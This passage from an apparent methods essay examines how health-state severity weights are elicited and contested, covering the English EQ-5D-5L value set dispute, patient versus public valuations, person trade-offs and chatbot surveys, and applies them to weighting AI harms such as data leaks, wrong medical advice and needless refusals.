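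Agreement between studies that share a protocol is weak evidence that the protocol is right. Suppose a particular first offer raises every weight by 0.1. Ten teams in ten countries could use it and get consistent results that all understate every loss by 0.1. Adding respondents would make the estimates more precise but would not remove the error. A researcher could find the error only by using a different first offer, which the protocol forbids. Even then, she would learn only that the two offers give different weights. She would need some other reason to prefer one, such as evidence that respondents stand by one answer once they understand what it implies.

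A shared protocol also makes results comparable only among the studies that follow it. Under the EQ-5D-Y protocol, adults imagine a ten-year-old in each health state. *Valuing health states for infants and toddlers* explains that researchers in the United Kingdom valued another children's questionnaire, the CHU9D, by asking adults to imagine themselves in the states. A health service that compares treatments scored on the two questionnaires is therefore also comparing two perspectives. Experts at a workshop reported in *Valuing EQ-5D-Y* agreed that the DCE part of the EQ-5D-Y protocol works well but were divided over how to place dead on the scale.

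Researchers can instead assign respondents at random to differently framed versions of the task and publish the weights from each. This shows readers how far the weights depend on framing choices that nobody can fully justify. The weights from each version are less precise, however, because splitting 1,000 respondents among four versions doubles the standard error. The spread between versions covers only the framings the researcher thought of trying, so it isn't a margin of error. The average of four doubtful framings may also be no closer to the truth than any one of them.

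The spread in weights is most useful when there is a decision to test it against. In the example with two AI assistants, B had 10 more leaks and 20 more pieces of wrong medical advice than A, but 200 fewer needless refusals. If a refusal has a weight of 1, A has the lower total whenever the weight of a leak plus twice the weight of wrong advice is more than 20. Suppose one version of a survey gives weights of 50 for a leak and 20 for wrong advice, and another gives 12 and 6. The sums are 90 and 24, so A has the lower total in both versions and the framing doesn't change the ranking. If a third version gives 8 and 4, the sum is 16 and B has the lower total. The developer then knows that the ranking depends on how the researchers asked the question, which a single protocol would not have shown.

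## What should be done with inconsistent answers?

Even a well-worded survey produces answers that contradict each other. For example, a respondent may value a life with severe pain above the same life with slight pain. She may have made a mistake, stopped paying attention, or seen no real difference between the two. Researchers have to decide whether to keep such answers, and their decision affects the weights.

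### Four kinds of inconsistency

The answers about pain are a *dominance inconsistency*. So are the answers of the Rotterdam students who ranked one state below another that was no better on any dimension. Some researchers also count ties as inconsistencies, where the worse state gets the same value as the better one.

*Intransitive* choices go in a circle. A respondent might prefer a leak of her email address to wrong medical advice, wrong advice to a week of needless refusals, and the week of refusals to the leak. No set of severity weights fits all three choices. But a circle can arise by chance. If she picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, then under the logit model she picks A over C 69% of the time. Her three choices will form a circle about 22% of the time, even though her underlying preferences have a clear order.

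Respondents also change their answers when an interviewer repeats a question, as the same students did. Repeating a question shows how noisy the answers are but not which one is right. Someone who misunderstands the task in the same way both times will still give consistent answers.

Answers bunch at round values such as five or ten years. Someone who answers only in whole years can't express a difference of less than 0.1 between two weights.

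| Problem | Time trade-off (TTO) or standard gamble | Discrete-choice experiment (DCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance inconsistency | visible if one of the valued states is plainly worse than another | visible only if the survey includes such a pair |
| Intransitive choices | not visible in the final values | visible only if the same person sees A with B, B with C, and A with C |
| Changed answers | visible if the interviewer repeats a question | visible if the survey repeats a pair |
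| Bunching at round values | visible | not visible, because respondents give no numbers |

Researchers can't detect intransitive preferences with a time trade-off because it gives each state a single number, and numbers always have an order. In a discrete-choice experiment, researchers have to set aside some questions to check for contradictions, and designers usually leave out pairs with an obvious right answer.

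### 996 interviews in England

A dispute over the English value set for the EQ-5D-5L shows how much these problems can matter. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, estimated the set from home interviews with 996 adults in 2012 and 2013. Each respondent valued ten health states by composite TTO, then chose one state from each of seven pairs.

The researchers excluded 84 people from the analysis, which left 912. Of those excluded, 23 had given all ten states the same value, and 61 had valued the worst state, 55555, no lower than the mildest state they saw.

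The researchers kept some other odd answers but interpreted them differently. For instance, 150 people gave a value of 0 to more than one state, nearly always including 55555. The researchers suspected these people were unwilling to call any life worse than death, so their model treated each 0 as "0 or lower", which statisticians call *censoring*. The model did the same for 27 people who gave 55555 a 0 but gave several milder states negative values.

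In the resulting value set, 55555 has a weight of −0.285, and 5.1% of all states are worse than dead. In the older UK value set, for the three-level questionnaire (the EQ-5D-3L), the minimum weight is −0.594, and more than a third of states are worse than dead.

When the researchers fitted the model to the TTO answers without restrictions, some worse levels got smaller deductions than milder ones. They therefore used a formula that rules this out, so the published deductions never shrink as a problem gets worse. Severe and extreme anxiety or depression ended up with almost the same deductions, 0.285 and 0.289.

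### What the quality review found

The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent review, with support from NICE. *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo, 2020) reports that 47% of the 912 respondents valued more than a fifth of their health states inconsistently, compared with 24% for the older UK value set. The table shows some of the reviewers' other counts.

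| Respondents who... | Before exclusions | After exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| had any dominance inconsistency, counting ties | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| valued more than a fifth of states inconsistently | 51.8% | 47.4% |
| gave another state a lower value than 55555 | 28.9% | 26.1% |
| used fewer than five different answers | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| answered only in whole years | 36.2% | 35.1% |

The exclusions barely improved the data. Ties explain much of the very high figure in the top row. Two thirds of respondents valued at least one other state no higher than state 55555, but only 29% valued one lower.

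The reviewers couldn't check the paired choices in the same way, because none of the 196 pairs contained a plainly better state. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, couldn't appear either, because the pairs used 392 different states and each state appeared in only one pair. The absence of contradictions in the choice data therefore doesn't show whether the data is good.

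More than half the respondents (54%) said it was difficult to decide where two lives became equal, and 49% found the choices between pairs difficult. Surprisingly, those who reported difficulty with the TTO gave fewer suspect answers. For example, they were about ten percentage points more likely to use at least five different values. The only explanation the reviewers could offer is that people who try hard notice that the task is hard, while those who answer "five years" every time find it easy. If so, researchers can't show that a survey's data are good by reporting that respondents found the questions easy.

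Hernandez Alava and colleagues also criticised the statistical model, which sorted respondents into three groups and multiplied the deductions by a different constant for each group. Doubling the constants and halving the deductions leaves every prediction the same, so the data can't determine either one. The software estimated them from a long series of random draws, which should settle into a stable pattern but had not done so after 60,000 draws, even when the reviewers fixed the constants. The reviewers also objected that some of the model's starting assumptions were unjustified and conflicted with the data.

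They concluded that the value set fell short of the standard needed for decisions about treatments.

### The reply from the value set's developers

Van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues, who had produced the value set, disputed nearly every point. In *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England* (2020), they argue that many of the supposed anomalies are real preferences. Someone who wouldn't give up any time to avoid slight trouble walking will value it the same as full health. Someone who finds both 44444 and 55555 terrible may value both at −1, the lowest value the task allows. A respondent who cares mostly about staying alive might value 55555 at 0.8, which leaves her only five possible answers for all the milder states.

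This is a strong objection to counting ties as errors. But it doesn't explain why more than a quarter of respondents valued some other state strictly below 55555, even though 55555 is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one.

The developers also disputed the comparison with the older value set. They counted respondents with at least one inconsistency, using the conventional definition, and included people whom the analysts later excluded. The share was 75.2% in the older study and 56.7% in theirs. But the older study asked each person to value 12 states instead of 10, which makes 66 pairs instead of 45 and gives people more chances to be inconsistent. The new count also doesn't address the reviewers' comparison, which was of how many people were *often* inconsistent after exclusions in both studies.

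The reviewers had pointed out that the interviews covered fewer than 3% of the 3,125 states. Van Hout and colleagues reply that the percentage is irrelevant, because the researchers chose the states so that a regression could estimate every deduction. The value set for another health questionnaire, the SF-6D, rests on 1.4% of its states. Their argument about the regression is convincing as long as problems add up the way the model assumes. The developers also defend their response rate of nearly 50% as reasonable for 45 minutes of questions about illness and death in someone's home.

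The reviewers found that suspect answers tended to follow one another, which the model didn't allow for. The developers plotted how far each respondent's successive answers were from the model's predictions and found almost no relationship between one error and the next. They point out that suspect answers can follow one another without erring in the same direction, so both findings could be correct.

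The developers had tried many versions of the model and got similar values. The estimates stayed the same to three digits when they changed the assumed shape of the errors in the choice data. They accept that different combinations of constants and deductions fit equally well, but see little harm because the predictions are identical. They also offered to publish the diagnostics so that others could judge whether the draws had converged.

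The most important question for severity weights is whether errors cancel out. Van Hout and colleagues show that inconsistent answers fall about equally far above and below the model's predictions, as consistent answers do. This suggests that inconsistent respondents didn't pull the values in one direction, but it can't rule out a bias that all respondents share, because the predictions are based on those respondents' answers.

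Errors also can't cancel out near the top of the scale. If a state's true value is 0.95, a mistake can lower the answer by 0.5 but raise it by at most 0.05. The developers therefore treated answers near 1 as censored, which raised the estimated values of mild states. The reviewers objected that this overvalues those states, since no true value can exceed 1.

For slight trouble walking (21111), the mean answer was 0.89, the median was 0.95, and the model's value was 0.942. At least one person gave it 0, meaning they would give up all ten years to avoid it. The developers see no sign of overvaluation in these numbers. That is fair if the model is meant to match the median, but for all five of the mildest states the model's value is well above the mean.

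Whether low answers for a mild problem count as mistakes has a large effect on the ratios between losses. The loss from slight trouble walking is 0.058 in the model and 0.11 in the mean answer. The worst state's loss of 1.285 is therefore 22 times as great using the model's figure and 12 times as great using the mean. An analyst of AI harms would face the same choice about respondents who say they would make an enormous sacrifice to avoid a needless refusal.

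Van Hout and colleagues also defend the value set by comparing it with other results. The choices between pairs and the TTO answers both gave the most weight to pain or discomfort, followed by anxiety or depression. This agreement is useful evidence because the choices don't share the TTO's problems with round numbers and ties. The team also cites "striking similarities" with value sets from Canada, the Netherlands and Spain. But all four countries used the same early version of the EuroQol interview. According to the reviewers, EuroQol later found major problems with data from that version, halted work on new value sets for a year, and revised the interview.

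A commentary from OHE, a health economics research organisation to which some of the value set's authors belonged, blamed NICE for the way it had set up the review. It argued that academics will always find shortcomings if someone asks them to look, and that there is no gold standard for such a study. Van Hout and colleagues add that the older value set never went through a formal quality review. NICE was therefore comparing a study with known flaws to one that nobody had examined as closely. (Hernandez Alava and colleagues did run their consistency checks on the older data, and it came out better on most of them.)

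### The 2026 replacement

NICE rejected the English value set, citing the review and reports from four independent experts. It noted that the English study was one of the first to use the interview, which EuroQol had since improved. NICE's *Position statement* told companies to map their five-level data onto the old three-level value set, so NICE kept using preferences from the early 1990s. It also recommended a new study with stricter oversight.

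Rowen and colleagues ran that study. They conducted 92% of the 1,200 interviews by video call and used composite TTO but no DCE. According to NICE, an independent team reviewed the plan in advance, checked the data at several preset points, and tested whether it could reproduce the modelling. The study's steering group included representatives of NICE, the government and EuroQol.

Rowen and colleagues also left out any value that the respondent said she would reconsider. This is better than deleting every tie, because she can keep the ties she meant and withdraw the rest. However, it depends on respondents making an effort, and someone who rushed through the interview may not check her answers carefully. Others may withdraw sincere answers because those answers look odd.

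The new value for the worst state is comparable to the old UK set's value of −0.594. Van Hout and colleagues had thought a new study was unlikely to reproduce the old set's features, such as its unusually wide range. If the new value is close to −0.6, the loss from the worst state is about a quarter greater than in the rejected English set. This doesn't prove that poor data caused the difference, because the two studies also differed in their samples, dates, interview versions and models.

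NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the ABPI, Britain's pharmaceutical trade association. A few months earlier, NICE had published estimates for the 39 past decisions that the Sheffield researchers revisited.

| Type of medicine | Cost estimates | Median change in cost per QALY |
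|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | −12% |
| Other conditions, life-extending | 11 | −9% |
| Other conditions, not life-extending | 11 | +59% |

For example, a migraine drug costing £20,000 per QALY under the old value set would cost about £31,800 after the median increase. A cancer drug would go from £40,000 to about £35,200. The last group in the table also includes treatments for psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnoea.

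NICE warns that 11 estimates are too few to generalise from. It also warns that most of these treatments had very small QALY gains to begin with, so a modest price cut could offset much of the increase. It doesn't expect a significant loss of access, based on confidential prices. Lamb reports that the ABPI, which represents companies that would prefer not to cut their prices, analysed 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines or have it restricted.

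These figures show how much can depend on a value set, but they don't measure the effect of removing bad answers. The switch replaced a three-level questionnaire with a five-level one, preferences from the early 1990s with recent ones, and older interview and modelling methods with newer ones. Any of these changes could have affected the results. NICE says the new set represents current preferences more accurately. The independent checks support this as far as interview and modelling errors are concerned, but they can't show whether the TTO itself distorts people's preferences.

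### When the interviewer causes the problem

Some inconsistent answers may come from the interview rather than the respondent. In England, Devlin and colleagues used 48 interviewers, each with a full day of training. The researchers checked each interviewer's data at least weekly and gave further training to those whose results looked unusual. The share of states that respondents valued as worse than dead still differed between interviewers.

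Some of the variation between interviewers could reflect real differences between respondents, since interviewers may have worked in different areas. But the TTO switches to a more complicated question for states worse than dead, and an interviewer who explains it badly could affect the answers of everyone she interviews. Only 1.5% of the English answers were between 0 and −0.5, while 4% were at the floor of −1. People may rarely think a state is only slightly worse than dead, or many may not have understood how to express that view.

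Interviewer effects also make the results less precise than you would expect from the number of respondents. Each English interviewer saw about 21 people on average. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the variation in answers came from differences between interviewers. The variance of a mean would then be about 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2 times as large as for independent answers, so a thousand interviews would be only as informative as 500. Deleting inconsistent respondents wouldn't solve this, since a badly explained task can produce consistent answers. An online survey avoids the problem, but nobody is there to notice that a respondent is confused.

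### Keep or delete?

The main argument for deleting inconsistent respondents is that careless answers bias the means as well as adding noise. Suppose a mild state has a true value of 0.95 and a severe one −0.30, so the severe state is 26 times as bad. Suppose also that a tenth of respondents pick values at random between −1 and 1, which average 0. The mean for the mild state falls to 0.855 and the mean for the severe state rises to −0.27. The losses are now 0.145 and 1.27, so the severe state appears less than nine times as bad. Larger samples don't remove this bias, because the random answers still pull both means towards the middle of the scale.

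But deleting inconsistent answers can create the opposite error. Suppose one state is truly 0.1 better than another. Because of noise, a third of respondents report a difference of −0.2, a third 0.1 and a third 0.4. The mean is the correct 0.1. If the analyst deletes everyone who put the states in the wrong order, the mean rises to 0.25, because the people whose errors exaggerated the difference look consistent and stay in the sample.

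Strict exclusion rules can also leave very few respondents. Excluding anyone with an inconsistency, including ties, would have removed 92% of English respondents. The weights would then reflect the preferences of an unusual minority.

Even the mild exclusion rule that Devlin and colleagues used removed some groups at higher rates than others. It removed 18% of respondents from ethnic groups other than white (from 82 to 67 people), compared with about 8% of white respondents. These groups were already underrepresented in the sample. The rule also removed 14% of people whose health limited them a lot, compared with 8% of those without limitations. The overall make-up of the sample changed little, but only because the researchers excluded so few people.

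The evidence on education is contradictory. Exclusions removed about 5% of graduates and 10% of other respondents. Most exclusions were for valuing a mild state no higher than 55555, yet in the reviewers' regression graduates were *more* likely to do this. The regression adjusts for other characteristics, but that seems unlikely to explain the reversal. One of the two papers may have the education categories the wrong way round.

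Devlin and colleagues wanted to exclude only answers that were clearly implausible. Giving ten very different states the same value is clearly implausible, as is valuing the worst state above a nearly healthy one, but a single reversal between two similar states is not. Analysts can keep such reversals and use a model that allows some respondents to be noisier than others, although the English dispute shows how hard such a model can be to check. They can also publish the weights with and without the doubtful respondents.

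Inconsistent answers may also result from unclear descriptions. Hernandez Alava and colleagues mention concerns that English speakers can't clearly distinguish level 4 from level 5, which for pain and anxiety means "severe" from "extreme". Someone who considers the two words equally bad will often put them in the wrong order by chance. If respondents to a survey on AI harms couldn't tell a "serious" leak from a "severe" one, deleting the people who mixed them up would leave only those who happened to guess right. It would be better to merge the two levels or describe what was leaked.

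## Whose answers should set the weights?

Most respondents in the studies so far were members of the public or students, imagining health problems they had never had. Researchers could instead ask people who live with those problems, or professionals who treat them. For AI harms, the equivalent groups would be users who imagine an assistant leaking their data, people whose data an assistant has leaked, and specialists in privacy or medicine.

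### Living in a state and imagining it

*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* separates two decisions that are easy to confuse. Researchers have to choose whether to ask patients or the general public, and whether people value their own health or a state described to them. These are separate decisions because patients can value described states other than their own, and members of the public can value their own current health.

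*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) reports a meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout of 30 studies that gave the same kind of valuation task to patients and to other people, mostly members of the public but also some professionals and proxies such as carers. Patients gave higher weights on average, but the gap depended on the method.

| Method | Patients' weights minus other people's | Number of estimates |
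|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off (TTO) | 0.05 | 25 |
| Visual analogue scale | 0.04 | 22 |
| Standard gamble (SG) | 0.01 (not significant) | 24 |

Peeters and Stiggelbout think the standard gamble shows no gap because people dislike risk so much that everyone's answers bunch near the top of the scale.

In the TTO, the gap depended more on what the patients were valuing. It was only 0.02 when both groups valued a described state, but 0.24 when patients valued their own health. The larger figure is based on just three estimates, and the contrasts between subgroups were no longer significant after correction for multiple testing.

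Even a gap of 0.05 changes the ratios between losses. If the public gives two states weights of 0.80 and 0.30, and patients give them 0.85 and 0.35, the worse state is 3.5 times as bad as the milder one according to the public (0.70/0.20) and 4.3 times as bad according to patients (0.65/0.15).

Other evidence is mixed. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, cites a meta-analysis in which patients gave lower TTO values than the public, although they gave higher values when they judged their own health. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* (2011), Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues had patients and healthy people judge 17 described states. The two groups largely agreed when they ranked the states or marked them on a line, but their TTO values differed widely. They may have agreed about how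 bad the states were but disagreed about how much a year of life is worth.

The gap between patient and public values probably varies by condition too. *A scoping review to create a framework* reports that patients gave significantly higher values than the public on a questionnaire for multiple sclerosis. Peeters and Stiggelbout did not estimate the gap for each disease, and they left out mental health. The results of their 30 studies varied too much for an analyst to safely turn public weights into patient weights by adding 0.05.

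### What patients know, and what they may have forgotten

The main argument for asking patients is that they know what the state is like. Healthy people tend to focus on what they would lose to an illness and overlook the parts of life it wouldn't affect. They also imagine the shock of falling ill more readily than living with the illness years later. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) collects arguments from 82 articles for and against asking patients.

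Healthy people underestimate *adaptation*, the ways people adjust to a long illness. Someone who can no longer cycle may take up a wheelchair sport, or get better at using the abilities she still has. Few would object to a weight that reflects these changes. But she may also have lowered her expectations, denied how ill she is, or forgotten what full health was like. Critics of using patients' own weights say that these adjustments hide a real loss. If a patient gives her state a weight of 0.8, the number doesn't show which kind of adaptation produced it.

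Users could adapt to an AI assistant in the same way. If it keeps refusing someone's medical questions, she may stop asking them and report that refusals hardly bother her. Her answer would be sincere, but it would leave out the loss of help she no longer expects.

Patients and healthy people also understate differences at different parts of the scale. A healthy person may think being paralysed on one side is about as bad as being paralysed and unable to speak, but to someone who is already paralysed, keeping her speech makes a big difference. Patients may understate differences between states near full health. Asking only one group will therefore distort some of the ratios between losses, even if the group's average weight is right.

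Some researchers worry that patients have a stake in the result, since exaggerating how bad a disease is would make a cure look more valuable. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients usually give health states higher values than the public does, which makes treatments that improve health look less valuable. I don't think this settles the matter, because a higher value also makes a treatment that extends life in the same state look better. People with a claim against an AI developer would have a clearer motive to exaggerate the harm, and the developer's employees would have a motive to understate it.

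The usual arguments for asking the public are that it pays for health care through taxes, and that public health care is a kind of insurance, so the weights should reflect people's preferences before they know which illnesses they will get. Helgesson and colleagues object that these arguments concern who should decide how to spend the money, and don't show that the public is better at judging how bad an illness is. They cautiously favor patients for that judgment, because patients are better informed.

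An AI developer could accept that the public should have a say in how cautious an assistant is and still doubt that most people know what happens to people whose medical records are leaked. A survey could address that doubt by telling respondents what victims went through before asking them to choose. The American panel that recommended public values in 1996 wanted a sample of "fully informed members of the community". Most valuation surveys don't meet that standard.

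### Britain and Sweden

In Britain, the public sets the weights, as NICE requires preferences from a representative sample of the UK population. NICE invited patients to help shape the new UK study, but their preferences got no extra weight in the values. It also accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out under the new value set.

Sweden has given patients a larger role. TLV (2017), the Swedish agency that decides which medicines to subsidise, preferred weights from people in the health state to averages from people who had only read a description of it. *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), the guidelines TLV has applied since 1 October 2026, requires weights to start from patients' own reports of their quality of life in that state, but the passage doesn't repeat the earlier preference. A company may collect these reports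 with a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, in which case it must name the value set, or give patients an SG, a TTO or a rating scale directly. A company could therefore apparently have patients fill in the EQ-5D and score their answers with the public's values, much as in Britain.

The usual reason for starting with patients, which the passage omits, is that health care exists to improve patients' health, and patients understand their own health better than people who can only imagine it. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, a study of back pain, gives this reason.

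Sweden has value sets based on both described and experienced health states. For *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, Sun, Chuang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 785 members of the public about described states. An older set, for the three-level EQ-5D, is based on the experience of more than 45,000 people. Its TTO weights range from 0.97 for no problems on any dimension to 0.34 for the worst state, 33333, according to *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system*. The range is therefore 0.63, compared with 1.594 in the old UK set, which is based on described states.

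Adaptation may explain part of the difference, but the sample may too. People in the worst state (33333) are rare and often too ill to answer a survey, so the Swedish weight for that state probably depends heavily on the statistical model and on the people who were well enough to take part.

Experience-based values also have the drawback that respondents value only their own state and never compare it with another. If one person has suffered a leak and another has suffered refusals, neither has said how the two harms compare, so the analyst can get a ratio only by assuming that both people used the scale in the same way. This matters more for AI harms than for health, because TTO respondents at least share a unit, the year of life, while users who rate their own bad experiences from 0 to 100 do not.

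### What experts can add

Experts are a third possible source, though there is less evidence about their values. In studies that used a visual analogue scale, Peeters and Stiggelbout found no reliable difference between patients' ratings and those of professionals or proxies, while the public's ratings were 0.07 lower than patients'. They suggest that professionals' ratings are closer to patients' because professionals have spent time with patients. The pattern is based on only six estimates and did not appear with the other methods.

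Experts can often say what an AI harm is likely to lead to. A fraud investigator, for example, may know how often criminals exploit a leaked address and what the victims lose. This helps researchers describe the harm and estimate its probability, but it gives her no special authority to decide how many needless refusals would be equally bad. A study could ask specialists to estimate the likelihoods and ask users or the public to judge how bad the consequences are.

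### The person trade-off

The first Global Burden of Disease study, in the 1990s, did rely on health professionals for its weights. It used the *person trade-off*, in which respondents compare groups of other people instead of versions of their own life. Suppose a health service can cure either 100 people of severe back pain or some larger number of people of hay fever, and each person would otherwise be ill for the same length of time. The interviewer varies the number of people with hay fever until the respondent can't choose. If she settles on 2,000, then

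100 × loss from back pain = 2,000 × loss from hay fever,

so severe back pain is 20 times as bad. To place both conditions on a scale that includes death, one of the options can be to save lives.

This method has some advantages for AI harms. An interviewer could ask how many needless refusals would be as bad as one leak of a medical record, and the answer would be the ratio an evaluator needs. Respondents don't have to say they would give up half a year of life to register a slight harm, and the victim can be someone other than the user.

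But the respondent is now dividing benefits among other people, and she may care about more than how bad each condition is. In a TTO, she might give up 20 times as many years to avoid back pain as to avoid hay fever. She might still refuse to leave 100 people in severe pain to help any number of people with hay fever, because she thinks the worst off should come first. Her answer then combines severity with a view about fairness. If a health service later gives extra priority to severely ill patients, as NICE does, it counts that view twice.

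Some respondents think it wrong to choose between patients and insist on helping equal numbers, which gives every condition the same severity weight. Others say no number of patients is large enough, which makes the ratio infinite. Answers can also stay too close to the numbers in the question, as they can to the first offer in a TTO.

Someone who considers one leak as bad as 10 pieces of wrong advice, and one piece of wrong advice as bad as 10 refusals, should consider one leak as bad as 100 refusals. People's answers often fail this kind of consistency check, perhaps because they pick a number that feels large without working out what it implies. A survey of AI harms could ask for all three comparisons and report how much the direct leak-to-refusal ratio differs from the product of the other two.

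A respondent who says that no number of refused recipes is as bad as one leaked medical record may fully understand the question. She rejects the idea that small harms to many people add up to a large harm to one. No finite severity weight can represent her view, so an analyst using such weights has to overrule her.

### Means, medians and disagreement

Averaging ratios can produce contradictions. Suppose one respondent says a leak is as bad as 10 refusals and another says it is as bad as a tenth of a refusal. The mean is 5.05, so a leak seems about five times as bad as a refusal. If the same answers are expressed as the number of leaks that are as bad as one refusal, they become 0.1 and 10. The mean is again 5.05, so a refusal now seems about five times as bad as a leak.

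The *geometric mean* avoids this. For two numbers, it is the square root of their product, which here is 1 in both directions. It gives no usable result if anyone answers zero or "no number is large enough". The median still works if fewer than half of respondents give such an answer.

Health economists usually place each respondent's answers on the usual scale from dead to full health, then average the resulting weights. This removes the contradiction, but it assumes that the distance between death and full health is the same for everyone. An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old may well disagree about how large that distance is. Giving a refusal a weight of 1 for every respondent in a survey of AI harms similarly assumes that everyone minds a refusal equally.

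The mean also has an advantage over the median when a scoring table adds up separate problems. For example, if one of three respondents loses 0.3 from pain only, another loses 0.3 from immobility only, and the third minds neither, the median loss is 0 for each problem. A table of medians would therefore give a loss of 0 for having both, even though two of the three people lose 0.3. The mean loss is 0.1 for each problem, and these add up correctly to the mean loss of 0.2 for having both.

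When groups disagree, using the mean weights instead of the medians can change which assistant has the lower total. In the example with two assistants, A has the lower total whenever the weight of a leak plus twice the weight of wrong advice exceeds 20. Suppose everyone gives a refusal a weight of 1 and wrong advice a weight of 5, but 60% of people give a leak a weight of 4 and the other 40% give it 40.

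| Weight used for a leak | Leak + 2 × wrong advice | Lower total |
|---|---|---|
| Majority and median: 4 | 14 | B |
| Minority: 40 | 50 | A |
| Mean: 18.4 | 28.4 | A |

With the mean, A wins although 60% of respondents have values that favor B. With the median, the minority's strong concern about leaks has no effect. The 40% might have good reason to fear a leak, as journalists with confidential sources or patients with a stigmatised illness do, or they might have misread the question. Whichever average the developer chooses, she should publish the ranking for each group, because no respondent's view matches 18.4. She should also publish rankings by country where answers differ.

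### Does it help to decide together?

Researchers could also let people discuss a question and agree on an answer. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this with 163 business students in *A comparison of individual and collective decision making* (2020). Everyone first valued three fairly mild health states alone, using both SG and TTO with a horizon of 50 years. Some students then repeated the tasks in pairs, talking until both were satisfied with the answer, and then once more alone. The others served as a control group, because people's answers may change simply with practice. They did an unrelated exercise before repeating the tasks alone.

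The weights rose with practice, by about 0.03 on average with each repetition. Among the students who always worked alone, the mean TTO weight of the worst of the three states rose from 0.50 to 0.56 and its SG weight from 0.58 to 0.62. Discussion had no detectable effect on the weights beyond that of practice, and it didn't narrow the gap between the two methods.

Students who worked in pairs became better at ranking worse states below milder ones. However, they had started out worse at this than the control group, and their joint answers only matched the control group's performance. Since students were assigned to pairs at random, part of the improvement may be regression to the mean.

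Earlier studies reported that deliberation changed people's weights, but they often had no control group, so their results may partly reflect practice. Practice also affects severity weights, because raising every weight by the same amount makes severe states look worse relative to mild ones. Practice rounds are cheaper than arranging discussions and may produce more settled answers.

The students were about 19 years old on average and probably had similar views, so they had little to argue about. Attema and colleagues suggest pairing doctors with patients, or students with retired people. For AI harms, a more revealing pair would be someone harmed by a leak and someone whose requests an assistant keeps refusing.

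### Could language models answer instead?

A language model can answer thousands of survey questions in an hour, which makes it a tempting substitute for human respondents. *How AI Chatbots Choose Medical Solutions* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a discrete-choice experiment run 150 times with each of six chatbots. The options varied in seven features of medical communication. The chatbots' choices gave a lot of weight to empathy, accurate diagnosis and clear treatment advice, and comparatively little to privacy and speed of response. The chatbots also differed. For example, cost mattered most for ChatGPT, and diagnostic accuracy for Gemini.

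The study estimates the chatbots' preferences but does not compare them with patients' preferences. If an analyst used the chatbots' preferences as severity weights, leaks might be rated as a minor failure, and the result would depend on which chatbot she asked.

Surveying one chatbot 150 times instead of surveying 150 people shows how much the chatbot's answers vary from run to run. More runs give a more precise estimate of its average answer, but they don't measure how much users disagree. An analyst could instruct the model to answer as a retired nurse or a teenager, but *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) cites researchers who argue that models can't portray such groups faithfully.

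That study tests whether language models can reproduce the value people place on travel time. Travel time suits this test because economists have spent decades estimating how much people would pay to save an hour on the road. There is much less human data on AI harms, so researchers would have to survey people before they could tell whether a model's answers can replace survey responses.

A model's answers to general questions about values may also differ from its choices in concrete cases. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares people and models on a values questionnaire and everyday scenarios. Its human participants answered 120 scenario questions, including five attention checks and five repeats with the options in a different order. A valuation study that uses models should include such repeats for them too, because an answer that changes with the order of the options does not reveal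 a preference.

These three studies are weak evidence for replacing human respondents with models. None of them uses a TTO, an SG or a person trade-off, and none covers harms from AI. Using models could also be circular, because developers train assistants to refuse certain requests and to treat certain outputs as harmful. A model's answer on whether a refusal is worse than a leak may therefore largely reflect its developer's policy. Models could still help find ambiguous wording before people take the survey.

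## What has been elicited so far about harmful content and AI harms?

An early attempt to put numbers on a long list of digital harms dealt with posts by people, not with the outputs of AI assistants. In 2021, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content, from clickbait to terrorism. (This is a different Jiang from the one who studied how Australians choose between health states.)

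Respondents read a short scenario, such as seeing a post that calls people from a certain country insects. They said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other types of content. For both, they could type any number in their own currency. They also rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Each respondent saw a random half of the 66 types, so each type got about 100 ratings per country. The severity score is the average of the fines and the removal spending.

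Letting respondents name any fine has two advantages over a five-point scale. There is no upper limit, so a respondent who thinks one post is a thousand times worse than another can say so. Zero is also meaningful, because it shows that she sees no harm. In principle, the answers are therefore on a ratio scale, which severity weights require.

In the United States, child exploitation imagery got the highest score, 258,633, and "engagement abuse", which includes clickbait, got the lowest, 17,453. The highest score was almost 15 times the lowest. On the five-point scale, the same two types got 4.68 and 2.48, a ratio of only 1.88. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the five-point scale hides how steeply severity rises. They may well be right, but neither ratio is reliable enough to use as a severity weight.

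### Why 1.88 and 15 are both doubtful

The ratio of 1.88 depends on how the researchers numbered the answers, from 1 for "not at all upsetting" to 5 for "extremely upsetting". Numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 would have given averages of 3.68 and 1.48, and a ratio of 2.5. Starting from 0 is arguably more sensible, since "not at all" should count as nothing, but it still assumes that the steps between the labels are equal.

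The five-point question also differed in measuring upset instead of punishment. Voter fraud or a leaked address can do a lot of harm without upsetting the person who sees the post, so part of the gap between 1.88 and 15 may come from this difference rather than from the scale's upper limit.

The larger ratio has a less obvious problem. Respondents answered in eight currencies, and some people think in hundreds where others think in millions. To make the answers comparable, Jiang and colleagues rescaled them so that each respondent's lowest answer became 0 and her highest became 550,000:

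rescaled answer = 550,000 × (answer − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

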